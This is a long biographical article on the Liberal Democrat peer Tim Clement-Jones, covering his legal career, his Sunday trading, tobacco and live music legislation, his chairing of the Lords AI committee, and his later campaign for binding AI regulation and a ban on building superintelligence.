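# Lord Tim Clement-Jones: from commercial lawyer to Liberal Democrat digital policy peer

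## Company lawyer, party organiser and peer

Tim Clement-Jones is a British solicitor and Liberal Democrat politician who has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, since 1998. He speaks for his party on science, innovation and technology, and he chaired the Lords committee that examined artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018. He became its chair at 67, after nearly four decades as a company lawyer, a party organiser, a partner in a large law firm and a peer. By then, two bills he had introduced in the Lords had become law.

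### Legal posts in television and retail

Clement-Jones spent the first part of his career as an in-house lawyer. In-house lawyers are employed by the company they advise, while solicitors in law firms serve many clients. The work covers contracts, disputes, property and the regulations that apply to the business.

From 1980 to 1984 he headed legal services at London Weekend Television, which held the weekend ITV franchise for London. Some biographies say he left in 1983, but UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones* gives 1984. In 1984 he became legal director of Grand Metropolitan Retailing, part of a drinks and hotels group that later merged into Diageo. He moved in 1986 to Kingfisher, the retail group that owned Woolworths and the DIY chain B&Q, and was its legal director and joint company secretary until 1995.

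The law that mattered most to Kingfisher's shops was the Shops Act 1950, which barred most of them from opening on Sundays. B&Q fought the ban in the courts, but in 1992 The Independent reported that the Advocate-General, who advises the European Court of Justice, had rejected the chain's argument that the ban broke European law. The remaining route was through Parliament, and Clement-Jones coordinated Kingfisher's contribution to the campaign of the Shopping Hours Reform Council, a body set up to get the Act changed. In September 1992 the council and the Consumers' Association took the campaign to the public. *Campaign for Sunday shopping intensifies* (Waterhouse, 1992) described a national tour, a petition, and postcards for shoppers to send to the Home Secretary. The organisers also had a Mori poll in which 67 per cent of people supported letting more shops open. Keep Sunday Special, an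 alliance of religious groups, the shopworkers' union Usdaw and more than 30 trade associations, opposed them.

It would be a stretch to credit the outcome to one company's lawyer, because Kingfisher was one large backer among many. The Sainsbury Archive's *Sunday shopping administration* includes records of a 1993 meeting between the chairmen of Kingfisher, Tesco, Asda, Boots and several other chains. Parliament passed a compromise, the Sunday Trading Act 1994. According to East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Sunday trading*, shops of more than 280 square metres may open for six hours between 10am and 6pm, while smaller shops may set their own hours.

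After becoming a peer, Clement-Jones asked retailers to pay for a campaign against the six-hour limit, which is still in force. The Grocer found little enthusiasm. Spar's managing director promised to fight him on behalf of small shops, and Safeway was "unlikely" to contribute. Usdaw's general secretary thought the pressure came from DIY and out-of-town retailers, the sector in which Kingfisher operated.

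### Government relations at DLA Piper

From 1996 to 1999 Clement-Jones was a director of Political Context, a political communications consultancy. He then joined the law firm DLA, now DLA Piper, and co-chaired its government relations practice until 2010.

Staff in such a practice follow bills, consultations and regulators' plans, work out how each could harm or benefit a client, and advise on how to put the client's case. When DLA Piper (2024) announced that the former Labour home secretary Lord Blunkett was joining its team, it described the service as help with "political and regulatory risk" and with the opportunities that political change brings. The firm added that he would follow the Lords code of conduct and do no consultant lobbying, meaning paid approaches to ministers on a client's behalf. DLA Piper (2020) had earlier noted that many of the practice's lawyers and policy staff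 once held senior elected or appointed posts. Both descriptions date from after Clement-Jones's time in charge.

Peers receive an attendance allowance rather than a salary, and many keep outside jobs. They must declare paid work and posts in the register of interests, a public list of anything that people might think influences them. Clement-Jones held posts at DLA from the start of his time in the Lords. Powerbase's *Tim Clement-Jones*, an entry in a campaigning wiki critical of lobbying, describes him as a lobbyist and the founder of DLA Upstream, the firm's lobbying subsidiary. It also quotes a legal magazine's view that the firm was "in prime position" to lobby for clients while he was a party spokesman. Such a wiki is a poor guide to anyone's motives, but his roles did overlap. From 2005 to 2010 he spoke for his party on culture and media while co-chairing a practice that advised businesses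 on government.

In 2011 he became London managing partner, responsible for running the office as a business and representing it in the City. A colleague quoted in Global Legal Post's *DLA Piper names new London managing partner* praised him for having "driven the public face" of the firm there. The Lawyer reported in October 2016 that Tom Heylen, a corporate partner, would take over in January 2017. Clement-Jones returned to trade, regulation and government affairs, including work on Brexit, according to TheLawyerMag's *DLA Piper appoints new London managing partner*. He remained a partner until 2018 and has since been a consultant to the firm.

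### Party offices and a seat in the Lords

Alongside his legal career, Clement-Jones chaired the Association of Liberal Lawyers from 1982 and the Liberal Party from 1986. As party chairman he looked after its organisation, while David Steel led it in Parliament. The party had fought the 1983 general election in alliance with the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which former Labour politicians had founded in 1981. The two parties fought the 1987 election together too, with disappointing results. He was chairman while they negotiated a merger, and he had a large part in it. The Liberal Party dissolved on 2 March 1988, and its successor is today's Liberal Democrats. Clement-Jones received a CBE that year for political services.

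He then helped manage the new party's finances, as chairman of its finance committee from 1989 to 1998 and as federal treasurer from 2005 to 2010. He became Baron Clement-Jones, of Clapham, on 17 July 1998, and Hansard (1998), the official report of Parliament's debates, records his introduction to the House of Lords three days later. He is a life peer, which means he is a member of the Lords for life but his children will not inherit his title. Party leaders nominate most life peers, often after long service to the party.

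In the Lords he soon became a frontbench spokesperson, who speaks for a party on one area of policy but has no executive power when that party is out of government. His first large brief was health. CogX's *Lord Tim Clement Jones*, a conference biography, dates the end of that brief to July 2004. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists his frontbench posts only from 2017, so it cannot settle the date. The exact dates in TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Clement-Jones* are a better guide. They show that he covered older people for most of 2004, was shadow health minister from that September, and moved to culture, media and sport on 22 February 2005. He gave up the culture brief on 11 May 2010, as his party went into coalition with the Conservatives. He held a brief on the creative industries from 2015 to 2017, and then took on the digital one.

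### How a peer outside government can change the law

No party has a majority in the Lords, so a few dozen Liberal Democrat votes can defeat the government on an amendment. The elected House of Commons can reverse the defeat. The bill then goes back and forth between the two Houses, which members call ping-pong, until one side gives way or they agree on a wording.

Peers also sit on select committees, cross-party groups that take evidence on a subject and report on it. The government replies but need not do what the report recommends. Clement-Jones served on the Lords communications committee from 2010 to 2015 and then on one that studied the built environment. All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are looser groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest. They have no official powers and may draw money and staff from outside Parliament.

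The last route is the private member's bill, which any member who is not a minister can introduce. Few become law without the government's help, because it controls most of the Commons timetable. Two of Clement-Jones's bills have become law, and in both cases ministers already wanted or had promised something close to what he proposed.

The first banned tobacco advertising. Labour had pledged a ban in its 1997 manifesto, and a government bill passed the Commons in February 2001 but ran out of time in the Lords before that year's election. Ministers then left it out of their next programme. Clement-Jones, his party's health spokesman, introduced the same text in the Lords in July 2001. Hansard (2001) records that he called himself the "frail instrument" of its return at second reading, the general debate on a bill's principles. The Lords passed the bill in March 2002, and ministers took it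 through the Commons. Hansard's *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Bill* records the Health Secretary, Alan Milburn, praising Clement-Jones's skill with the "self-same Bill" during the Commons debate.

Opponents of the ban on tobacco advertising doubted that advertising made people smoke. Clement-Jones had argued that the burden of proof lay with them, given the possible gain to public health. An MP who wanted research into the ban's effects replied, in Hansard's *Commission of body to study the effects*, that whoever wants to ban something should have to prove the case. Some biographies get the law's name wrong and date it to 2003. The Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002 received Royal Assent on 7 November 2002, according to TSO, the official publisher. The mistake over the year probably arose because the first bans, on press and billboard advertising, took effect in February 2003.

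### The Live Music Act 2012

Civil servants had already written the tobacco bill when he took it up. His work on the Live Music Act took much longer and began with a concession he later regretted.

Before the Licensing Act 2003, a pub in England or Wales could put on one or two musicians without an entertainment licence, under a rule nicknamed "two in a bar". The 2003 Act merged nine licensing schemes into one and abolished the exemption. Most public performances of live music now needed a licence, and putting one on without a licence was a crime. Liberal Democrat peers defeated the government over this and won exemptions for small performances. As the bill passed back and forth between the Commons and the Lords, they settled for a new clause, section 177, instead. Clement-Jones later told the Lords that they had done so "naively, perhaps", in the second reading debate that Parallel Parliament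 (2011) reproduces.

Section 177 was flawed because it helped only venues that already had a music licence and held no more than 200 people. It suspended some of the conditions a council had attached to the licence, such as limits on the number of players. The Live Music Forum, which ministers had set up to study the new law, found no venue owner or licensing officer who had used the section. It also found that 29 per cent of the small venues that had relied on "two in a bar" never applied for permission to have live music under the new system.

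Clement-Jones introduced his first Live Music Bill in the 2009-10 session. It would have exempted licensed venues holding fewer than 200 people until midnight and brought back "two in a bar". The Labour government preferred its own plan, which covered indoor performances until 11pm in venues for up to 100 people. Morning Advertiser's *'Licensing Act hasn't killed off live music'* (2010) reported Lord Faulkner's case for the government. He said that midnight was too late on weekdays, that councils should have a say, and that "two in a bar" discriminated against larger groups. He also said that the number of premises licensed for live music had risen by 11 per cent between 2007 and 2009.

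That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because pubs that had relied on the old exemption had not needed such a licence. The number of licences could therefore rise while the number of small places with music fell. Still, the forum itself had judged the Act's overall effect on live music "broadly neutral", with the harm falling on certain small venues. Faulkner was right that live music had survived, but Clement-Jones had the stronger argument about back rooms in pubs.

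The bill reached the Commons and fell at the 2010 election. He introduced a new version that July, when his party was in government and the coalition agreement included a promise to cut red tape for live music. At second reading in March 2011 he told peers that Westminster council had wanted Tate Britain to get an entertainment licence for a Turner Prize-winning sound installation, a recording of the artist singing a folk song. He argued that requiring a licence for every small gig was disproportionate because other laws already dealt with noise and safety. He expected supporters of the licensing rules to justify them, whereas on tobacco he had put the burden of proof on opponents of restriction.

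Lord Stevenson, for Labour, admitted that "we got it wrong" with the 2003 Act, but he reminded the House of the people who live next door to pubs. The Local Government Association was lobbying against looser rules. The government offered its support on conditions, chiefly that the exemption end at 11pm, because the last public consultation had not covered later hours. Clement-Jones accepted the 11pm limit in July 2011 at committee stage, when members examine a bill line by line. He said in Parallel Parliament's *Live Music Bill Debate* (2011) that he was content to move the amendment "to ensure government support", and he hoped that a wider consultation would lead to the midnight limit being restored.

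The Lords passed the bill in October 2011, and Don Foster, the Liberal Democrat MP for Bath, steered it through the Commons. It was most at risk on 20 January 2012, because MPs debate private members' bills on only a few Fridays a year, opponents can talk until time runs out, and forcing an end to the debate takes 100 votes. In *Live Music Bill* (2012), the industry body UK Music asked its supporters to email their MPs so that 100 would attend. The bill passed that day. By then even the Local Government Association had come round to the bill, according to CMU's *Lords approve final amendments to Live Music Bill* (2012).

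In his closing speech in the Lords, Clement-Jones credited others with much of the work (Parallel Parliament, 2012). Andrew Grimsey, a licensing lawyer, had drafted the bill. The campaigner Hamish Birchall and Tom Kiehl, a researcher in the Liberal Democrat whips' office, had kept it going. The bill received Royal Assent on 8 March 2012. UK Music (2012) counted only five private members' bills that had started in the Lords and become law in the previous decade.

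The Act came into force on 1 October 2012, in England and Wales only. The official notes to the *Live Music Act 2012* set out three exemptions from the need for a licence, all of them between 8am and 11pm:

- unamplified live music in any venue, with no limit on the audience;
- amplified live music in premises with a licence to serve alcohol for drinking there, before an audience of up to 200;
- amplified live music in workplaces that have no licence under the 2003 Act, or only one for late-night refreshment, again before up to 200 people.

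Section 177 had based the limit on the building's capacity, but the new limit applied to the audience on the night, so a large pub could use the exemption for a small gig. A pub that qualifies no longer needs permission in advance, but if its music causes trouble, neighbours can still ask the council to review its licence, and the council can then impose conditions on live music there.

In April 2015 a government order raised the audience limit in pubs and other licensed premises to 500 and extended the licensing exemption to recorded music, as Poppleston Allen's *Your guide to the Live Music Act* explains. The cut-off stayed at 11pm.

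## Chairing the Lords AI committee and other cross-party work

Clement-Jones became the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesman in the Lords on 9 June 2017. On 29 June, according to UK Parliament, he became chairman of a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He already co-chaired an informal parliamentary group on AI that had started that January. The committee had to study one subject, report and then dissolve. Its report, unlike his two bills, could not change the law.

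### How the committee worked

The House of Lords asked its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), gives a full account of how the committee worked. The thirteen members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. None was an AI researcher, so they took on the computer scientist Mateja Jamnik as specialist adviser.

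The committee called for evidence in July 2017 and received 223 written submissions. Between October and December it questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind in London, Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups in Cambridge, and a technology team at the BBC. A data science firm taught them to program a neural network, software that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple processing units. The National Cyber Security Centre briefed them in private.

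The committee also commissioned a history of British AI policy, which gave grounds for caution. Sir James Lighthill's 1973 review harshly criticised much basic AI research. Ten years later the government launched the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort that failed to make British computing firms more competitive.

### Principles first, and no general AI law

The committee concluded in its summary that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage", though later in the report it objected more narrowly to "blanket" AI-specific regulation. Members thought existing regulators understood their own fields best and should deal with AI within them, provided the government gave them enough money and powers. The UK still takes this sector-based approach. The committee did not rule out a later law, and expected its ethical principles to support one if it proved necessary.

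There were five principles:

- People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
- AI should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use AI to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
- All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
- No AI system should have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

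These are not binding, and they are broad enough that few companies would object to them. The second had the most practical force, because the committee warned that if companies did not make their systems easier to understand, regulators might have to ban opaque technology from sensitive areas of life. That seriously threatened deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, because even its developers often cannot explain a particular result.

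The members worried that a few large companies would become too powerful by controlling so much data. They wanted the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices monopolies, to review the problem without waiting for a complaint. They also favoured data portability, which lets people move their data from one service to another, and data trusts, which are arrangements for sharing data on agreed terms.

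Witnesses disagreed about whether existing law could deal with an AI system that malfunctioned or made a harmful decision. The committee asked the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, to clarify the law rather than trying to settle who should be liable itself. The committee expected AI to improve many jobs, eliminate many and create others that nobody could yet name, so it focused on arguing for retraining and did not forecast net job losses.

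The committee's sharpest disagreement with the government concerned autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a far more demanding test than most other governments used. A country with such a definition can promise never to build autonomous weapons while developing ones that its allies would call autonomous. The committee asked the ministry to match its definition to theirs.

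The members gave long-term risk little weight. They had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". Citing the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, they wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. This part of the report has aged worst, as general-purpose language models made it out of date within about five years. The report's account of nearer dangers has held up much better. It opens with an imagined day in which someone has apparently put an MP's face into a compromising video, and a scammer's email copies the writing style of the reader's partner.

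Clement-Jones's own view is hard to distinguish from the committee's. In the press notice for the report, UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, he spoke of a "unique opportunity" to shape AI for the public's benefit and to lead other countries on its ethics. Opening the Lords debate that November, he praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018). A chairman is expected to defend the agreed text, so neither statement proves that he would have written the same report alone. But there is no sign that he wanted an AI law in 2018 and failed to persuade the committee, and he came to support one only later.

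### The government's reply and the 2020 follow-up

Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers responsible for science and for digital policy, called the report "well-informed" in a covering letter to Clement-Jones. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) described the government's reply as "broadly supportive". The report was easy for the government to support because it did not call for an AI law, and the government had no plans for one.

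Much of the government's reply relied on three new bodies. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on ethics, the Office for Artificial Intelligence would coordinate policy across departments, and the AI Council would bring in outside experts. The government had announced all three before the committee finished, and the committee's report has an appendix of recommendations addressed to them. The bodies could therefore take up the committee's ideas, but their existence doesn't show that ministers had adopted those ideas.

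The committee's specific proposals had mixed results. The Ministry of Defence refused to change its definition of an autonomous system. The committee had wanted companies to share the cost of AI doctorates, and in 2019 the government announced 16 doctoral training centres funded by industry and the state. The committee had also asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The UK held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it focused mainly on the danger from the most advanced AI models, a subject the committee had largely set aside.

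Because the committee had dissolved, the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees, checked on progress. It published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020), its two main conclusions were that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better and that it should move from deciding what the ethics were to building them into real systems. The second was also awkward for the original committee, whose main product had been a set of principles. To improve coordination, the Liaison Committee wanted a Cabinet committee on AI and a five-year strategy.

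It did not call for a general law, according to *AI in the UK*, a commentary by the law firm CMS that contrasted the British position with the European Union's. Four months later the European Commission proposed its AI Act, a single law covering many uses of the technology.

The government formally responded in February 2021 with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That September ministers published a ten-year National AI Strategy, so the call for a long-term plan had some success, though others had also asked for one. The Lords did not debate the follow-up report until 25 May 2022, seventeen months after it appeared, by which time much of its evidence was out of date. Opening the debate, Clement-Jones stressed how fast AI was developing (Hansard, 2022).

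### The all-party group on AI

The APPG on AI has lasted much longer than the select committee. Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* traces it to a general meeting in 2016 and a launch in January 2017. APPG AI (2023) listed its chairs as Clement-Jones and the Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe, who left the Commons in 2024.

Clement-Jones was still co-chair of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) in June 2026, though most biographies that call him co-chair are several years old. The group's brochure for its 2026-27 programme, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names him as co-chair with the Labour MP Allison Gardner. The group held its annual general meeting on 26 January, and mySociety's *APPG Register Changes*, a log of alterations to Parliament's official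 register, shows no change of officers at that time. Gardner is the registered contact, the MP who answers to the parliamentary authorities for the group's compliance with the rules.

A co-chair's main public task is to preside over evidence sessions, at which companies, academics and campaigners speak to MPs and peers. The programme provides for at least six a year, as well as policy briefings and four meetings of an advisory board. The sessions resemble a select committee's, but the group cannot summon witnesses and the government need not reply to anything it publishes. The group overstates its position when it claims to be the "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI in Parliament, because the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is also permanent and has formal powers.

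The sessions show how the subject has changed since 2018. In January 2026 the group's agenda included how to "evaluate, align, and safely deploy" increasingly general AI systems. In May the group asked whether Britain depended too heavily on American cloud companies and whether its regulation was too vague compared with the EU's AI Act.

Big Innovation Centre, a think tank headed by Professor Birgitte Andersen, has been the group's secretariat from the start. It organises the programme, produces the reports, and handles publicity and relations with outside partners. Other organisations pay it for this work, so the group receives staff work and no cash. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024) reproduces the register entries. The first funders, in 2017, were Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC, the law firm Olswang and Oxford University. Microsoft and Oracle were among the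 funders in 2020. For the year to October 2025 there were 19, including BT, Santander, Duolingo, the public agency Innovate UK and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. mySociety puts that year's support at between £90,001 and £91,500. By 23 February 2026 the register showed no current benefits for the group, although Big Innovation Centre was still its secretariat in June.

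Critics of outside funding usually object that it buys access to legislators and a say in what they discuss, under an official-sounding name. The Commons Committee on Standards warned in 2022 that APPGs were open to this kind of improper influence. The group's own answer is fairly weak. It thanked sponsors in its 2023 programme for enabling it to "raise the ambition", and it promises "impartial, evidence-based insights" in its 2026 brochure. Disclosure is a better defence, because anyone can look up who paid.

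Most of the funders are consultancies, law firms, banks and universities, which use AI or advise on it, and they do not all want the same rules. DLA Piper, where Clement-Jones is a consultant, does not appear in the published lists. Microsoft would probably not have chosen a session on dependence on American technology companies.

The advisory board is harder to defend. It meets every quarter to review the group's "strategy, and direction". Thirteen of its 20 members in 2026 came from organisations that had helped to pay for the secretariat in 2024-25. Organisations that have paid for the group's work therefore get a regular opportunity to influence its agenda, which charities or unions without the money may not get. None of this shows that a sponsor changed a conclusion.

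### Weapons, online safety and digital property

The Lords returned to autonomous weapons in 2023 with a select committee on AI in weapon systems, chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons. Clement-Jones was a member from January to November. Some biographies say he initiated the committee, but at most he supplied the idea. Any peer can propose a subject for a temporary committee, but the Liaison Committee chooses among the proposals and the House approves the choice. The subject had certainly remained unresolved for him since the ministry's refusal in 2018.

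The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out in December 2023. It contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. The main finding was that the government had fallen short of its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" in using military AI. Members wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, and a working definition of an autonomous weapon system.

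Ministers again declined to adopt a definition. They argued that international humanitarian law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee, whatever the weapon was called. That is a reasonable point about the legality of a particular attack, but a less persuasive reply to a committee trying to establish which systems the government's assurances cover.

His work on online safety led to more legislation. In July 2021 he joined a committee of MPs and peers, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, that examined the draft Online Safety Bill. The bill would require social media and search companies to protect users from illegal and harmful material. UK Parliament lists him as a member until May 2024, but the committee reported in December 2021. Its members wanted the bill to cover fraudulent paid advertisements and all pornography sites. Ministers accepted both changes before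 introducing the bill in March 2022, and it became the Online Safety Act 2023. The committee had an advantage over the AI inquiries because the government had already committed to legislating and had a text to amend.

He also sat on the committees that took evidence on two narrower, technical bills. One bill gave electronic trade documents, such as bills of lading for cargo, the same legal effect as paper ones. The other confirmed that some digital assets, including crypto-tokens, can count as property. Both bills are closer to his old work as a company lawyer than the debate on AI ethics is.

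### The OECD and the Council of Europe

According to his biographies, he was also a founding member of the parliamentary group on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that adopted AI principles in 2019. The group lets legislators compare what their countries are doing but has no power to make rules.

The biographies also list him as a member of the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Between 2019 and 2021 the committee studied whether a treaty on AI was feasible and what it might contain. A successor committee negotiated the treaty, which requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UK signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

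## The case for AI legislation from the Liberal Democrat front bench

Clement-Jones was the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords from June 2017 until 19 February 2023. The next day he took on a wider brief covering science, innovation and technology, and UK Parliament still gave that as his title in June 2026. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department of the same name, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in July. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) described the pressure on ministers to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science. Clement-Jones told peers that many people had welcomed the focus the department brought to the subject. In September he was still speaking "on behalf of the Liberal Democrats" on technology bills, according to UK Parliament.

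### From principles to binding rules

By 2026 Clement-Jones was asking for the kind of general AI law that his committee had advised against in 2018. He seems to have changed his position in stages. In 2021 he introduced a bill on algorithms, but it covered only public authorities. The first firm evidence that his front bench supported something broader dates from March 2024, when the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill had its second reading in the Lords. Holmes argued in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) that it was "time to legislate and to lead". The bill would have created an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators. At its final Lords stage, Holmes thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches in *Motion* for supporting all its principles.

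The shift therefore came between 2021 and March 2024. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that period and probably contributed. Clement-Jones prefers to stress continuity. In January 2026 he reminded peers that the 2018 committee had recommended following the Warnock inquiry, which worked out the ethics of embryo research in the 1980s before Parliament legislated on it. But the committee did not want AI legislation at that stage.

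The subtitle of his 2024 book, *Living with the Algorithm: Servant or Master?*, raises a recurring issue in his later speeches, whether people will keep control of the systems they build. CXOTalk, which has interviewed him several times, summarises his approach as finding practical ways to assess risk, leaving room for innovation and seeking ethical rules that countries can share.

On 8 January 2026, Clement-Jones called for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers", to be in place before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Much of the legislation's content would come from international technical standards on risk management, testing, monitoring and transparency, so Britain would not have to invent its own. He also wanted the law to define safety broadly enough to cover financial, social and mental harm. Later that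 month he added an economic argument, that people will be slow to adopt AI unless they are confident that humans control it.

### The bill on automated public decisions

His most detailed proposal, the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, is much narrower than a general AI law. He introduced it in September 2024 as a fuller version of the 2021 bill, which had not become law. The new bill dealt with automated decision-making, in which software makes or largely determines decisions about people. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* gives its main aims as compulsory impact assessments and transparency standards across the public sector.

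The bill would have required a public authority to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a written account of a system's likely effects and risks, before buying the system, and to revise the assessment whenever it updated the system. The authority would also have had to publish a transparency record of what the system did and how officials used it. People affected by a decision would have been entitled to an explanation of how the authority had reached it in their own case, and those who still disagreed could have gone to an independent dispute resolution service. The bill would also have banned systems that nobody could scrutinise.

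Suppose a department uses software to score benefit claims for fraud risk. A woman who has moved house four times in two years gets a high score, and an official who has seen the score refuses her claim. Under the present rules, her letter gives a reason, perhaps that she has not proved her address, but it might not mention the software. She can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal. Data protection law gives people extra safeguards, including human intervention, when software alone makes a significant decision about them, but these may not help her because an official made the decision. She could win her appeal without learning that the software gives higher scores to people who move often, and the next claimant would face the same fault.

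Under the bill, the department would have had to consider that risk before buying the software. She, or an advice charity, could have learned from the public record that the software existed. The department would have had to explain what part her score played in the refusal, and she could have taken the dispute to the new service. None of this would have guaranteed her the money. She can already appeal to an independent tribunal, so the main gain would have been knowing what to challenge there.

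Both larger parties objected to the bill at its last Lords stage on 7 February 2025, according to the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2025). The Earl of Effingham, for the Conservatives, thought the definition of an algorithmic system was so broad that it covered processes that don't involve a computer. He pointed out that some systems change daily and that the bill would require a new assessment for every update. He also thought assessments before purchase might be unworkable for pilot projects. He preferred to require public bodies to have due regard to five general principles, such as fairness and transparency.

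The point about updates is a good one, though limiting the duty to significant changes would address it. His alternative is weaker, because a department can have due regard to fairness without telling the woman in the example anything.

Lord Leong, for the Labour government, argued that ministers were already doing much of this through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe the tools they use. The standard had become mandatory for government departments, and after a slow start they had published 14 new records in December and 10 more the week before the debate. Clement-Jones had objected in opening the debate that the standard did not require impact assessments or human oversight and left out councils and police forces. Leong listed local authorities among the bodies covered, but the mandate applies to central government, and the standard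 is optional for councils.

Clement-Jones thanked him but still thought that ministers were not "going far enough". The Lords sent the bill to the Commons, where it got no further before the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026, and private members' bills cannot carry over into a new session. He has since tried to get parts of it into government legislation. In January 2026 he supported an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, tabled by his colleague Lady Doocey, that would have made every police force in England and Wales disclose the algorithmic tools it uses that affect people's rights. According to UK Parliament, he found much of the minister's answer about an alternative standard for the police "encouraging".

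### Superintelligence and the missing law

The 2018 committee had hardly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field, but eight years later Clement-Jones was calling for an international ban on building it. In a debate on 29 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he told peers that he was still optimistic about AI's potential but "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory". He had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal by more than 300 prominent people. The ban it proposes would last until scientists broadly agree on how to build such a system safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

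Ministers want existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones objected that by the time a superintelligent system was in use, people would already have lost the ability to control it. He said of the sector-by-sector approach, "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator". The objection also applies to less powerful systems. A hospital regulator can test a diagnostic tool, but it has no say over how an American company trained the model inside it, or over what that model does in the company's laboratory.

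He was less convincing on how to reach a worldwide agreement. He cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and said every country had signed it within two years. It came into force within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a company or country that thinks superintelligence would put it ahead of its rivals has no comparable substitute. Clement-Jones conceded that the United States had rejected any moratorium.

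Three weeks earlier he had interrupted Leong to ask whether the sectoral approach gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. That choice is difficult, but Labour's 2024 manifesto had already identified models as the layer to regulate when it promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful ones. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that by November 2025 a minister could not confirm when any bill would appear. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one.

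Clement-Jones called this "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" on 4 June, in a short debate Holmes had secured on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. There was no bill before the House. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He also cited its finding that 48 per cent rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries, which is weaker support for his case because it is less than a majority.

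He then asked why ministers, with a mandate from their own manifesto, would not bring forward a cross-sector framework. This overstated the promise, because Labour had committed itself to rules for a few developers of very powerful models, and a framework for every use of AI in the economy goes much further. His complaint that nobody had explained the change was stronger. When the Conservative Lord Harper pressed her on it, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators know their own sectors, but both things were equally true in 2024, when Labour made the promise.

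He also attacked the bill that ministers did plan, on regulating for growth. It would set up sandboxes, in which businesses can test products under relaxed rules. Government briefing notes suggested that ministers could permanently disapply a law after a successful trial. He feared a "Henry VIII power grab", in which ministers would gain the power to change Acts of Parliament without a new Act.

### A treaty and the Australian example

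Clement-Jones has also looked to an international treaty for binding AI rules. According to the Law Gazette, the Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to assess the risks and effects of AI systems used by public and private bodies. Britain has signed the convention but must ratify it before these duties become binding. In March 2025, he presented it as proof that the principles of the European Convention on Human Rights still mattered after 75 years (Parallel Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025).

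He asked in June 2026 when Britain would ratify the convention, and whether it was time to champion binding international obligations instead of voluntary commitments that had "clearly failed". Lloyd gave no date. She replied, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the convention creates no new human rights obligations and lets each country choose how to apply it, including through sector-led regulation. If she is right, ratification would require the government to change little, which weakens the treaty as a route to the law he wants but also leaves ministers without an obvious reason for the delay.

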